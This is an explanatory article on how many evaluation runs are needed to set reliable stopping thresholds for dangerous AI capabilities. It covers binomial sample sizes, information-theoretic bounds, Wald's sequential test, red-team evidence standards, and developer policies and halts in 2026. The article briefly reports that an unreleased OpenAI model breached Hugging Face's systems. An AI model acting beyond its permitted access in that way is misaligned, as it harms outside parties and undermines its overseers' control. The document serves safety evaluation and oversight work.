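# Sample sizes needed to set reliable stopping thresholds on AI safety evaluations

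## What a stopping threshold on a safety evaluation is

A stopping threshold on an AI safety evaluation is a level of danger, fixed in advance, at which a developer undertakes to halt the training or the release of a model. The companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and several have published policies that tie the findings to action. Among the features these policies share, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if worrying abilities emerge before the right safeguards are in place. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

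Developers cannot directly observe how dangerous a model is, so they estimate it from a limited number of attempts at a limited set of tasks. Because models behave partly at random, a second batch of attempts would give a somewhat different score. A promise to halt at 30% is therefore only as reliable as the estimate compared with that threshold, which depends heavily on the number of attempts.

A run is one scored attempt by a model at one evaluation task. The safety measure is the true quantity that the runs are used to estimate, such as the rate at which the model would complete a dangerous task over an endless series of attempts. The danger line is the value of the safety measure at which the developer should halt, and the trigger is the estimate at which the developer actually halts.

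The trigger can be set below the danger line, and usually should be. If the danger line is 30%, a model whose true rate is exactly 30% will score below 30% in nearly half of all evaluations, so a developer who waits for a score of 30% before stopping will let nearly half of such models through. A missed crossing occurs when the developer continues even though the model's true measure is past the danger line. A lower trigger makes missed crossings rarer but causes more false stops, in which the developer halts a model whose true measure is acceptable.

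### From runs to an estimate

In a hypothetical example, a developer evaluates an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. A success rate of 20% is acceptable, and a rate of 30% calls for a halt. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of a false stop when the true rate is 20%, and at most a 5% chance of a missed crossing when it is 30%. The gap is the difference the evaluation has to detect, which here is ten percentage points.

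If each run succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the number of successes in n runs follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k successes is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n runs succeed. Three successes in ten runs have a probability of 20% if the true rate is 20%, and of 27% if it is 30%. So the result favours the dangerous model, but barely. A developer who halts at three or more successes in ten will commit a false stop 32% of the time with the acceptable model, and a missed crossing 38% of the time with the dangerous one.

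The natural estimate of p is the share of the n runs that succeed. Its standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of 20%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points for 10 runs and 4 points for 100. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Suppose 25 of 100 runs succeed. With 0.25 in place of the unknown p, the standard error is 4.3 points, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 16.5% to 33.5%. The 95% describes the method. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. This interval contains both the acceptable rate and the danger line, so after 100 runs the developer still cannot rule out either one.

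Statistical power is the probability that a test detects what it is designed to detect. Here it is the chance of a halt when the true rate is 30%, which is one minus the chance of a missed crossing. With 100 runs and a trigger of 25 successes, power is 89%, the chance of a missed crossing is 11%, and the chance of a false stop at a true rate of 20% is 13%. Both error rates are more than double what the developer wanted. Moving the trigger lowers one but raises the other, so the developer needs more runs to lower both. A model with a true rate of 25% will reach this trigger slightly more than half the time. The developer set no limit on errors in the gap between 20% and 30%, and has to accept either result there.

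All of this assumes that runs are independent and share one success rate. Repeated attempts at the same few tasks are correlated, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

### Three questions about a line

In the agent example, the developer needs to know whether the safety measure is past a given line. The model already exists, and the line has already been set at 30%. The number of runs needed depends mainly on the width of the gap and on the errors the developer will tolerate.

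*Where does the measure cross the threshold?* Here the developer wants to find a point on a scale, such as the amount of training at which the agent's success rate will pass 30%, or the task length at which a model starts to fail half the time (its "time horizon"). The developer has to spread its runs along the scale, and the result is a point estimate with an uncertainty range.

Stopping loses time, money and whatever good the model would have done, while continuing risks harm. The best threshold balances these. More runs on one model cannot determine it alone, because it also depends on the size of these losses and harms and on how the process tends to develop after each possible stopping point. Optimal stopping theory deals with problems of this form.

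Developers have found this last question hard in practice. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, described months of work on it at Anthropic. His team could measure separate skills, such as persuasion or hacking, but could not defend any particular combination of skill levels as the point where danger begins. He noted that it is also hard to make a convincing case from a few examples that a model *cannot* do something. As a partial remedy, the team gathered statistics on single interactions, simulated a year-long deployment with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and worked backwards to a threshold.

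A threshold derived from the acceptable risk in deployment can be extremely low. If a deployment involves 300,000 interactions and the developer will accept a 5% chance of even one successful attack, the tolerable rate is about one in six million per interaction. An evaluation of a few hundred runs is far too small to measure such a rate. Thresholds like 20% and 30% make sense only if the test tasks are much easier than ordinary use, or much more likely to produce failures, and somebody then has to justify the link between test results and ordinary use.

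"Threshold" can also refer to a rule for stopping the evaluation or a rule for stopping the model. A developer can stop the evaluation once the evidence is sufficient and let the model continue. Suppose the threshold is a 30% success rate and the agent fails 40 runs in a row. An agent with a true success rate of 30% would produce that result less than once in a million evaluations, so further testing against that threshold wastes money. Stopping the model is a decision about training or release, and a rule for one kind of stopping does not necessarily settle the other.

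### The thresholds in developers' policies

The published policies of the leading developers do leave it open. Their thresholds are mostly descriptions in words of what a model can do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. To turn this definition into something like the agent example, OpenAI would have to pick a set of systems, count successes, and decide what share of those systems counts as "many".

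Under its framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It can then resume, whatever the model's score. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

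Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) includes a numerical threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate (two years' worth of progress in one) and can plausibly attribute much of the doubling to automation. OpenAI's comparable threshold for self-improvement is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months".

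These numbers are thresholds on the pace of progress across a whole field or company, though they look like thresholds on danger. There is only one history of AI progress and nobody can rerun it, so the binomial reasoning above is of little use here. Anthropic's baseline includes the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. "Extended" means at least three model generations, which could be a very small sample.

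Crossing a threshold at Anthropic also does not necessarily halt development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next capability level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans (security projects, monitoring of internal AI development, published risk reports) from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company declines to follow unilaterally. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has or will imminently have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has that lead. It can also choose to pause at any other time.

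Anthropic writes in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed an earlier version of the research threshold, but acknowledged that reaching this conclusion took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

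Competent readers can disagree about whether a stopping threshold has been met, as the events of November 2026 show. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic declared the research threshold met, based on its expectations for future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows for expected as well as observed progress. But in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers, who had extensive access to private data, thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They agreed with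 Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Without an agreed estimator or a stated error rate, it is hard to say what evidence would have settled whether the models had crossed the threshold.

Google DeepMind comes closest to separating the trigger from the danger line. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 17, continues a scheme of Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. When it introduced the scheme, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to raise an alert before a model reached such a level. After an alert, the company would apply a mitigation plan that focuses on security and deployment and considers benefits as well as risks. More recently, Google DeepMind (2025) described the early warnings as still the core of its risk assessment, and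 said that it applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. This puts the trigger below the danger line, but in describing the alert the company does not specify how far below or how often the warning may fail. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Neither OpenAI's table of thresholds nor Anthropic's attaches a number of runs or a tolerated error rate to any line.

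### The halts of 2026

OpenAI halted some of its work in August 2026. In its August 18 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company named two developments behind its decision to slow down. First, an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Second, a test had given preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

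Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused runs of its frontier models in research clusters if those runs could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour before going ahead with the large run, but gave no figure for how much evidence would be enough.

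Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused all activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, because preliminary evaluations could not "rule out" the Critical level. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had designated the model Critical after further evaluations, which led to stronger safeguards.

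A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on safety. In the agent example, the developer would halt unless the results were incompatible with a true rate of 30%. With ten runs and a 5% error limit, only zero successes would meet that test, and a model at the acceptable rate of 20% has zero successes about 11% of the time. The developer would rarely miss a model that had crossed the threshold, but would wrongly halt the acceptable model in 89% of cases. More runs would make wrongful halts much less frequent under the same standard. OpenAI's choice to act on preliminary evidence and then keep testing therefore seems sensible, although it did not present the decision in statistical terms, and neither August announcement cites a preset numerical threshold.

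Later in the year, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January for yet another reason, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training and needed time to meet them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

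OpenAI now has some preset stopping rules that respond to single events. The monitoring system it described in August pages the responsible teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), by November the company was also training models in environments without an internet connection and stopping work automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. One detection is enough to trigger such a rule, so the developer doesn't need to estimate a rate before acting, though it still needs to know how often the detector misses an event. A single attempt can't distinguish a model that shows an ability in 20% of attempts from one that shows it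 in 30%, so there the developer has to count how often the ability appears.

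## How many runs a single yes-or-no decision needs

A developer measuring how often an ability appears has to choose how many attempts to run. In the agent example, 100 runs were too few to distinguish an acceptable success rate of 20% from a dangerous one of 30% while keeping the probability of each type of error within 5%.

### Telling two rates apart

The developer needs a trigger far enough above 20% to avoid false stops and far enough below 30% to avoid missed crossings. With more than a few dozen runs, the observed success rate follows roughly a bell curve around the true rate, and 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its centre (with another 5% equally far below). So the trigger has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above the acceptable rate, p₀, and at least 1.645 standard errors below the danger line, p₁. Both conditions can hold only if the gap has room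 for the two distances together:

1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) + 1.645 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n) ≤ p₁ − p₀.

Solving for n gives

n ≥ [1.645 · (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

To distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one, the inner square roots are 0.400 and 0.458, and n is about 200. The trigger is just under 25%, so the developer halts at 50 or more successes in 200 runs. The exact binomial probabilities for this rule are 5.0% for a false stop and 5.1% for a missed crossing, so the bell curve is a good enough approximation here.

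The formula divides by the gap and then squares the result, so the number of runs grows roughly as 1/gap². The developer needs about 750 runs if the danger line is 25% instead of 30%, and about 17,600 if it is 21%.

Lowering the error rates adds far fewer runs than narrowing the gap. To cut both error rates from 5% to 1% in the original example, the developer replaces 1.645 with 2.326, which only doubles the number of runs, to about 400. A developer who worries more about missed crossings than false stops can limit missed crossings to 1% and leave false stops at 5%, which takes about 300 runs and a slightly lower trigger.

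To determine a sample size, a developer has to name an acceptable rate as well as the dangerous rate at which it will halt. With only a promise to halt at 30%, a developer who wanted to be right about every model on either side would have to distinguish 30% from 29.9%, then from 29.99%, and so on without end.

### Why no analysis of the same results can do much better

About 200 runs is the minimum, whatever the analysis, if each run yields only a success or a failure, independently and at a constant rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (a basic theorem about choosing between two fully specified possibilities) implies that the best test compares how probable the data are under each possibility. Here that comparison depends only on the number of successes, so the best test is to halt when that number exceeds a fixed count.

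A different argument shows where the 1/gap² comes from, and it also works in harder problems where nobody can write down the best test. Suppose two models are identical except that one succeeds in 20% of runs and the other in 30%. The developer sees n results without knowing which model produced them. *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* uses this setup to study how small any test can make the larger of the two error probabilities.

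The answer depends on how different the two models' results are. One measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over results from one model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each result is under that model than under the other. For a single run it is

D = 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.7) ≈ 0.0257.

The total divergence over n independent runs is nD. When the gap is small, D is close to gap²/(2p(1 − p)), so halving the gap reduces the information from each run to about a quarter.

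The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns this divergence into a limit on what a test can achieve. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any single event (the "total variation distance"). The inequality, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) describes as useful for lower bounds of this kind, is

V ≤ √(1 − e^(−nD)).

An order to halt is one such event. Whatever rule the developer uses, its probability of halting the dangerous model can exceed its probability of halting the acceptable one by at most V. The probabilities of a false stop and a missed crossing must therefore add up to at least 1 − V, which is at least ½ · e^(−nD). If the developer wants each error to be no more likely than δ, it follows that

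n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / D.

With δ at 5%, any method needs at least 63 runs to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 30%, 230 runs for 20% and 25%, and about 5,300 for 20% and 21%. These minimums are a little under a third of what the actual test needs, and both grow at the same rate as the gap narrows, so the bound is loose by a constant factor.

Pinsker's inequality, which is better known than the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, limits V to √(nD/2). *On f-Divergences* notes that Pinsker's bound is the tighter of the two only while the total divergence, nD, is below about 1.594. Once nD reaches 2, Pinsker's bound no longer rules out a test that never errs. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always leaves some chance of error, so it correctly implies that the required number of runs keeps growing, in proportion to log(1/δ), when the developer lowers the tolerated error δ.

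The argument covers every way of analysing the same results, but the developer can still collect more informative ones. Recording how many steps of an attack the agent completed may teach an evaluator more per run than recording only whether it finished, though the evaluator then has to show that partial progress predicts full success. Testing on tasks where the acceptable and the dangerous model differ more would also reduce the number of runs needed. A sequential test lowers the average number of runs by stopping early when the evidence is clear.

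### Harms that never appear in the test

Many of the harms that developers worry about most are rare, and an evaluation may produce none. The bell curve is a poor approximation in that case, but the exact calculation is easy. If a model causes harm in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To keep this chance below δ, the developer needs

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

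With a 5% error limit, a developer needs 299 runs if the harm rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

This is the exact binomial test with zero successes, as *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) points out. Solving the same formula for the harm rate gives an upper limit of 1 − δ^(1/n) after n runs without harm, or roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Ten clean runs exclude only harm rates above 26%, and a hundred exclude those above 3%.

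The number of runs needed here grows as 1/p. The gap between zero and p is p, and the earlier formula divides by the square of the gap, but results also vary less when harm is rare. The variance of a single run is p(1 − p), which is nearly p for small p, so it cancels one of the two factors of p.

A rule that releases a model only after 299 clean runs will rarely miss a harm rate of 1%, but it can also block acceptable models. If the developer considers a rate of 0.1% acceptable, a model at that rate has a 26% chance of producing at least one harmful result in 299 runs. The developer can reduce these false stops by running more tests and permitting a few failures. With 473 runs and one permitted failure, the chance of missing a 1% rate is still 5%, but the chance of a false stop drops to 8%. With 628 runs and two permitted failures, the chance of a false stop drops to about 3%.

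A developer needs many more runs when the acceptable rate of harmful results is closer to the dangerous rate. Distinguishing a 0.5% rate from a 1% rate, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes about 3,100 runs, and the developer would halt at 23 or more harmful results. So 299 runs are enough only if the developer expects acceptable models to produce almost no harmful results.

### Attackers who can try again

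An attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300.

A developer who has set a danger line of 1% per attempt may therefore have set it far too high. If the developer expects an attacker to make 100 attempts and wants the chance of any success to stay below 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be below 0.051%. The developer needs 5,841 clean runs to exclude that rate with a 5% error limit. With both limits at 5%, the developer needs about 58 clean runs for every attempt the attacker can make. Even a developer who accepts a 50% chance of a successful attack needs more than four clean runs per attempt.

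In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a firm that tests AI models on cyberattack tasks, calculates an expected cost per success by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. In one challenge, which involved breaking a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 a run, so an attacker could expect to pay about $224 for a success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a task as practically solved.

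The same approach works when no run succeeds. After n runs without a success, the success rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of what the evaluator has spent. An evaluator who stops after spending $10,000 can conclude that a success would cost at least $3,300 on average, while one who stops after $2 can only conclude that it would cost at least 67 cents. An attacker with better tools or cheaper computing could pay less.

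Retries do not always matter this much. Irregular acknowledges that when a skilled attacker, often a state or state-aligned group, targets a specific live system, a failed attempt might alert the defenders or permanently close that route. The attacker then gets few attempts, so the success rate per attempt is a better guide to the risk.

### Deriving the standard of evidence from the cost of errors

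The 5% limits used so far are conventions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) instead derives the standard of evidence from how serious each of the two errors would be. It covers red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. Kaur, who works at a company lab, APIsec Research Labs, claims no new mathematics.

The method compares two possibilities: the model causes harm at a dangerous rate p, or it does so at an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of p. Let O₀ be the odds that the model is dangerous before the test (even odds are 1). If n prompts produce no harm, the developer should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio

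Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

Now let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected cost if the probability that the model is dangerous, times L, is no greater than the probability that it is acceptable. This means that the odds after the test must be at most 1/L. Those odds are O₀ · Λ, so the developer needs Λ ≤ τ, where

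τ = 1/(L · O₀).

For example, if an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a delay and the odds start out even, τ is 0.01, and the clean result has to shift the odds a hundredfold. The algebra is correct, and I get exactly Kaur's figures when I recalculate the required numbers of prompts.

| Dangerous harm rate | Clean prompts to exclude it with a 5% error limit | Clean prompts for a hundredfold shift (Kaur) |
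|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

Kaur's numbers are about three times as high for two reasons. A hundredfold shift is a stricter standard than a 5% error limit, and a dangerous model is harder to distinguish from an acceptable model that causes harm half as often than from a harmless one. The starting odds matter less than one might expect. At a harm rate of 1%, a developer who starts with a 10% belief that the model is dangerous needs 478 clean prompts, and one who starts at 90% needs 1,351.

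If the developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot provide a hundredfold shift for harms rarer than about one in 11,000. For such harms, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

The 915 prompts are enough only if all of them come back clean, and a model at the acceptable rate of 0.5% has about a 1% chance of that. Kaur's formula can account for harmful outputs. Each one doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, and about 138 more clean prompts cancel it out. But a model at 0.5% produces a harmful output every 200 prompts on average, so the evidence in its favour builds up slowly. A hundredfold shift in the odds would take around 3,000 prompts, close to the 3,100 runs that the fixed test needs for the same two rates.

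Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. At a 1% harm rate and 520 prompts, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. Both results favour safety in this case, so the comparison doesn't show safety evidence outweighing danger evidence, as it may seem to. A dangerous model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three, so seeing only one is also reassuring. Kaur explains that the direction of the evidence changes, but not where the paper first presents the comparison.

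Kaur then used simulation to estimate the statistical power of eight existing test suites, meaning how often each would detect that one model causes harm half as often as another (0.5% of the time instead of 1%). The largest suite, SafetyBench (2,100 prompts), would detect this 59.3% of the time. The well-known AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400) would do so 22.6% and 18.7% of the time, and XSTest (250) 14.9%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 3,679 prompts for each model. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites were large enough.

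These results are little evidence of the suites' quality, since the simulation distinguishes them only by number of prompts. XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, not whether it produces harmful outputs. The comparison is also harder than a stopping decision, because the developer has to estimate two rates instead of comparing one with a fixed line. For a single model and a danger line of 1%, about 2,000 prompts would limit missed crossings to 5% and clear a model with a 0.5% harm rate in 80% of cases. Kaur also concludes that current public benchmarks can support even the hundredfold shift at a 1% harm rate. SafetyBench has enough prompts for this, but AdvBench and HarmBench have fewer than the 915 required.

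Better attacks can reduce these numbers far more than extra prompts can. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, and three failed campaigns are enough to meet the hundredfold standard. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failures shift the odds less than eightfold. A developer needs to try a campaign on a model known to be dangerous and on an acceptable one to know which kind it is. A hundred prompts within one campaign count as a single trial, because the attacker chooses each prompt in light of earlier answers.

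### Claims that an ability is absent

Safety reports often claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats such a claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and may claim the ability is absent only if the observed number of successes would be improbably low under that assumption.

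Like the "cannot rule out" standard, this test favours a halt when data are scarce, so small evaluations often cannot support a claim of absence. With a 5% error limit, showing that a success rate is below 10% takes at least 29 runs, even if every run fails. Showing that it is below 1% again takes at least 299.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of models lacking certain abilities were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The evaluations were too small to provide good evidence of whether the models had those abilities.

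Evaluators who test for many abilities at once need even more runs, because each test is another chance to declare a dangerous model safe. The Bonferroni correction, one of the corrections in the paper, divides the error limit by the number of abilities. For ten abilities and an overall limit of 5%, each test gets a limit of 0.5%, so the evaluator needs 528 clean runs per ability to exclude a rate of 1%, or 5,280 in total.

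Readers can check such claims only if developers publish the number of harmful results and the number of trials. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found exact figures for both on only one harm measure.

### What three or six successes in ten can decide

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, publishes its counts of successes and attempts. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer checkpoint of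 the same model and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Ten runs are too few for the interval based on the standard error, but the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact interval. The lower end of the 95% interval is the true success rate that would produce a result at least this high 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate that would produce a result at least this low 2.5% of the time. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. For 6 in 10, it runs from 26.2% to 87.8%.

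Whether these results are sufficient depends on the danger line. AISI did not set one for the test, but if a developer had promised to halt at a success rate of 5%, 3 successes in 10 would have been enough. If the line were 30%, the same result would be inconclusive, because the interval includes both 20% and 30%. In the agent example, 6 successes in 10 would justify a halt, since a model at the acceptable rate of 20% would do that well less than 1% of the time. Those 6 successes would be only borderline evidence that the true rate is above 30%.

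The two results also do not show that the newer checkpoint is better at this particular attack. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, a difference of three or more successes would occur by chance about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test (a standard way of comparing two small counts). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 31 attempts with each checkpoint. However, AISI had other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger. It also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that attack before.

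All of these numbers apply to one simulated network without active defenders. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and expected success to keep rising with a higher limit. At 100 million tokens each, the 200 runs needed to separate 20% from 30% could use up to 20 billion tokens for one model on one task.

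## Stopping the evaluation early without raising the error rate

An evaluator can often stop well before 200 runs, for example if the agent fails its first 40 attempts. But the evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as enough evidence, because stopping whenever the results look convincing raises the error rate.

### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

Suppose an evaluator plans 200 runs, checks the results after every 20, and stops the first time an ordinary test puts the success rate significantly above 20%. Each check has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping the evaluation of an acceptable model, and a false result at any of the ten checks is enough to stop it. The total risk is lower than the 40% that ten separate evaluations would produce, because later checks include the earlier runs. Under the normal approximation, it is about 8% for two equally spaced checks, 13% for five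 and 17% for ten.

If the runs continue indefinitely, the estimate will eventually differ from the true rate by more than any fixed number of standard errors, so an evaluator who kept checking would eventually halt every model whose true rate is 20%. In *Cer-Eval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same point about benchmarks that evaluators rescore as new questions arrive, where the chance of at least one wrong conclusion approaches one.

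A crude fix is to divide the 5% limit by the number of looks. With ten looks, each test has a limit of 0.5%, and the planned maximum rises from 200 runs to about 320.

### Wald's test, run by run

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a better method in the 1940s for quality control. His sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total that starts at zero. After each run, the evaluator adds the logarithm of how many times more probable the result is at the danger line than at the acceptable rate. In the agent example, the two possible increments are

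success: ln(0.3/0.2) = +0.405

failure: ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.134.

If α is the limit on false stops and β the limit on missed crossings, the evaluator halts the model when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and clears it when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With both limits at 5%, the boundaries are +2.944 and −2.944, the logarithms of 19 and 1/19. Every sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least 19 times as probable for the dangerous model, at 30%, as for the acceptable one, at 20%. So if the test halts the dangerous model 95% of the time, it halts the acceptable one at most 5% of the time.

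One success offsets about three failures. The evaluator halts if the first eight runs all succeed and clears the model if the first 23 all fail. After 100 runs, the evaluator halts at 31 or more successes, clears the model at 19 or fewer, and otherwise continues testing.

Wald's test can take more attempts than an ordinary test to conclude that the success rate is too high. AISI's 6 successes in 10 attempts would bring the total to only 1.90, and the evaluator would need three more successes in a row to order a halt. This is because the test compares how probable the results are at a true rate of 20% and at 30%, and a score of 60% is surprising at either rate.

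The average number of runs equals the average final total divided by the average change per run. At a true rate of 20%, the total changes by an average of 0.2 × 0.405 − 0.8 × 0.134 = −0.0257 per run, the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. The test ends near −2.944 in 95% of cases and near +2.944 in 5%, so the average final total is −2.65 and the average number of runs is about 103. At a true rate of 30%, the average change is +0.0282 per run, and the average number of runs is about 94.

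At a true rate of 24.8%, successes and failures cancel out on average, so the test ends only when chance carries the total to a boundary. The average number of runs is the square of the boundary divided by the variance of one increment, 2.944²/0.0541, or about 160. The fixed test always takes 200 runs.

| True success rate | Chance of a halt | Average runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 23 |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 37 |
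| 20% | 5% | 103 |
| 24.8% | 50% | 160 |
| 30% | 95% | 94 |
| 40% | over 99.9% | 36 |

These figures are slightly too low because the total usually jumps a little past the boundary. This overshoot raises the averages by less than a tenth and makes errors slightly rarer than the limits allow. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) is a recent example of a small research programme on this problem.

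No other test with the same two error rates has a lower average length than Wald's when the true rate is either 20% or 30%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved this in 1948 for a choice between two fully specified possibilities, as *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) recounts. The proof does not cover rates in between, where Wald's test runs longest. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) instead sets a limit on expected length that must hold for every possible distribution of results, then looks for the test within that limit that has the smallest weighted sum of errors.

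Some evaluations run much longer than the average. About one in ten evaluations of a model at 20% would need more than 200 runs. At 24.8%, more than a quarter would need more than 200, and around 3% would need more than 500. An evaluator with a limited budget can cap the test at 400 runs and halt any model whose result is still undecided by then. This does not increase missed crossings, and it adds at most about one percentage point to the false-stop rate for a model at 20%.

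The other practical difficulty is that evaluators rarely do one run at a time. *Asymptotically Optimal Multistage Hypothesis Tests* notes that most of the theory assumes they do, although n single experiments often cost much more than one experiment of size n. An evaluator who launches 20 agents in parallel and updates the total when they finish will use roughly half a batch more runs than necessary. This is a minor drawback compared with waiting for each 20-hour task to end before starting the next.

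### The saving when an ability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a version of Wald's sequential test for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They report that it gives the same guarantees as their fixed-sample test with up to 40% fewer trials on average. This saving assumes that the trials are independent and the ability is truly absent. A model close to the safety threshold would need more trials to clear.

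Some designs cannot save any runs when the model is harmless. A sequential version of the 299-run test for a 1% harm rate cannot clear the model after 250 clean runs, because a model with a 1% harm rate would have an 8% chance of producing the same result. The test can end early only to fail the model, when a harmful output appears.

Stopping early saves runs when the test design allows a few failures. The fixed test needs about 3,100 runs to distinguish a 0.5% harm rate from a 1% rate. Wald's test needs about 1,700 on average if the true rate is 0.5%, and a model that never causes harm passes after 585 runs.

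### Guarantees that hold whenever the evaluator stops

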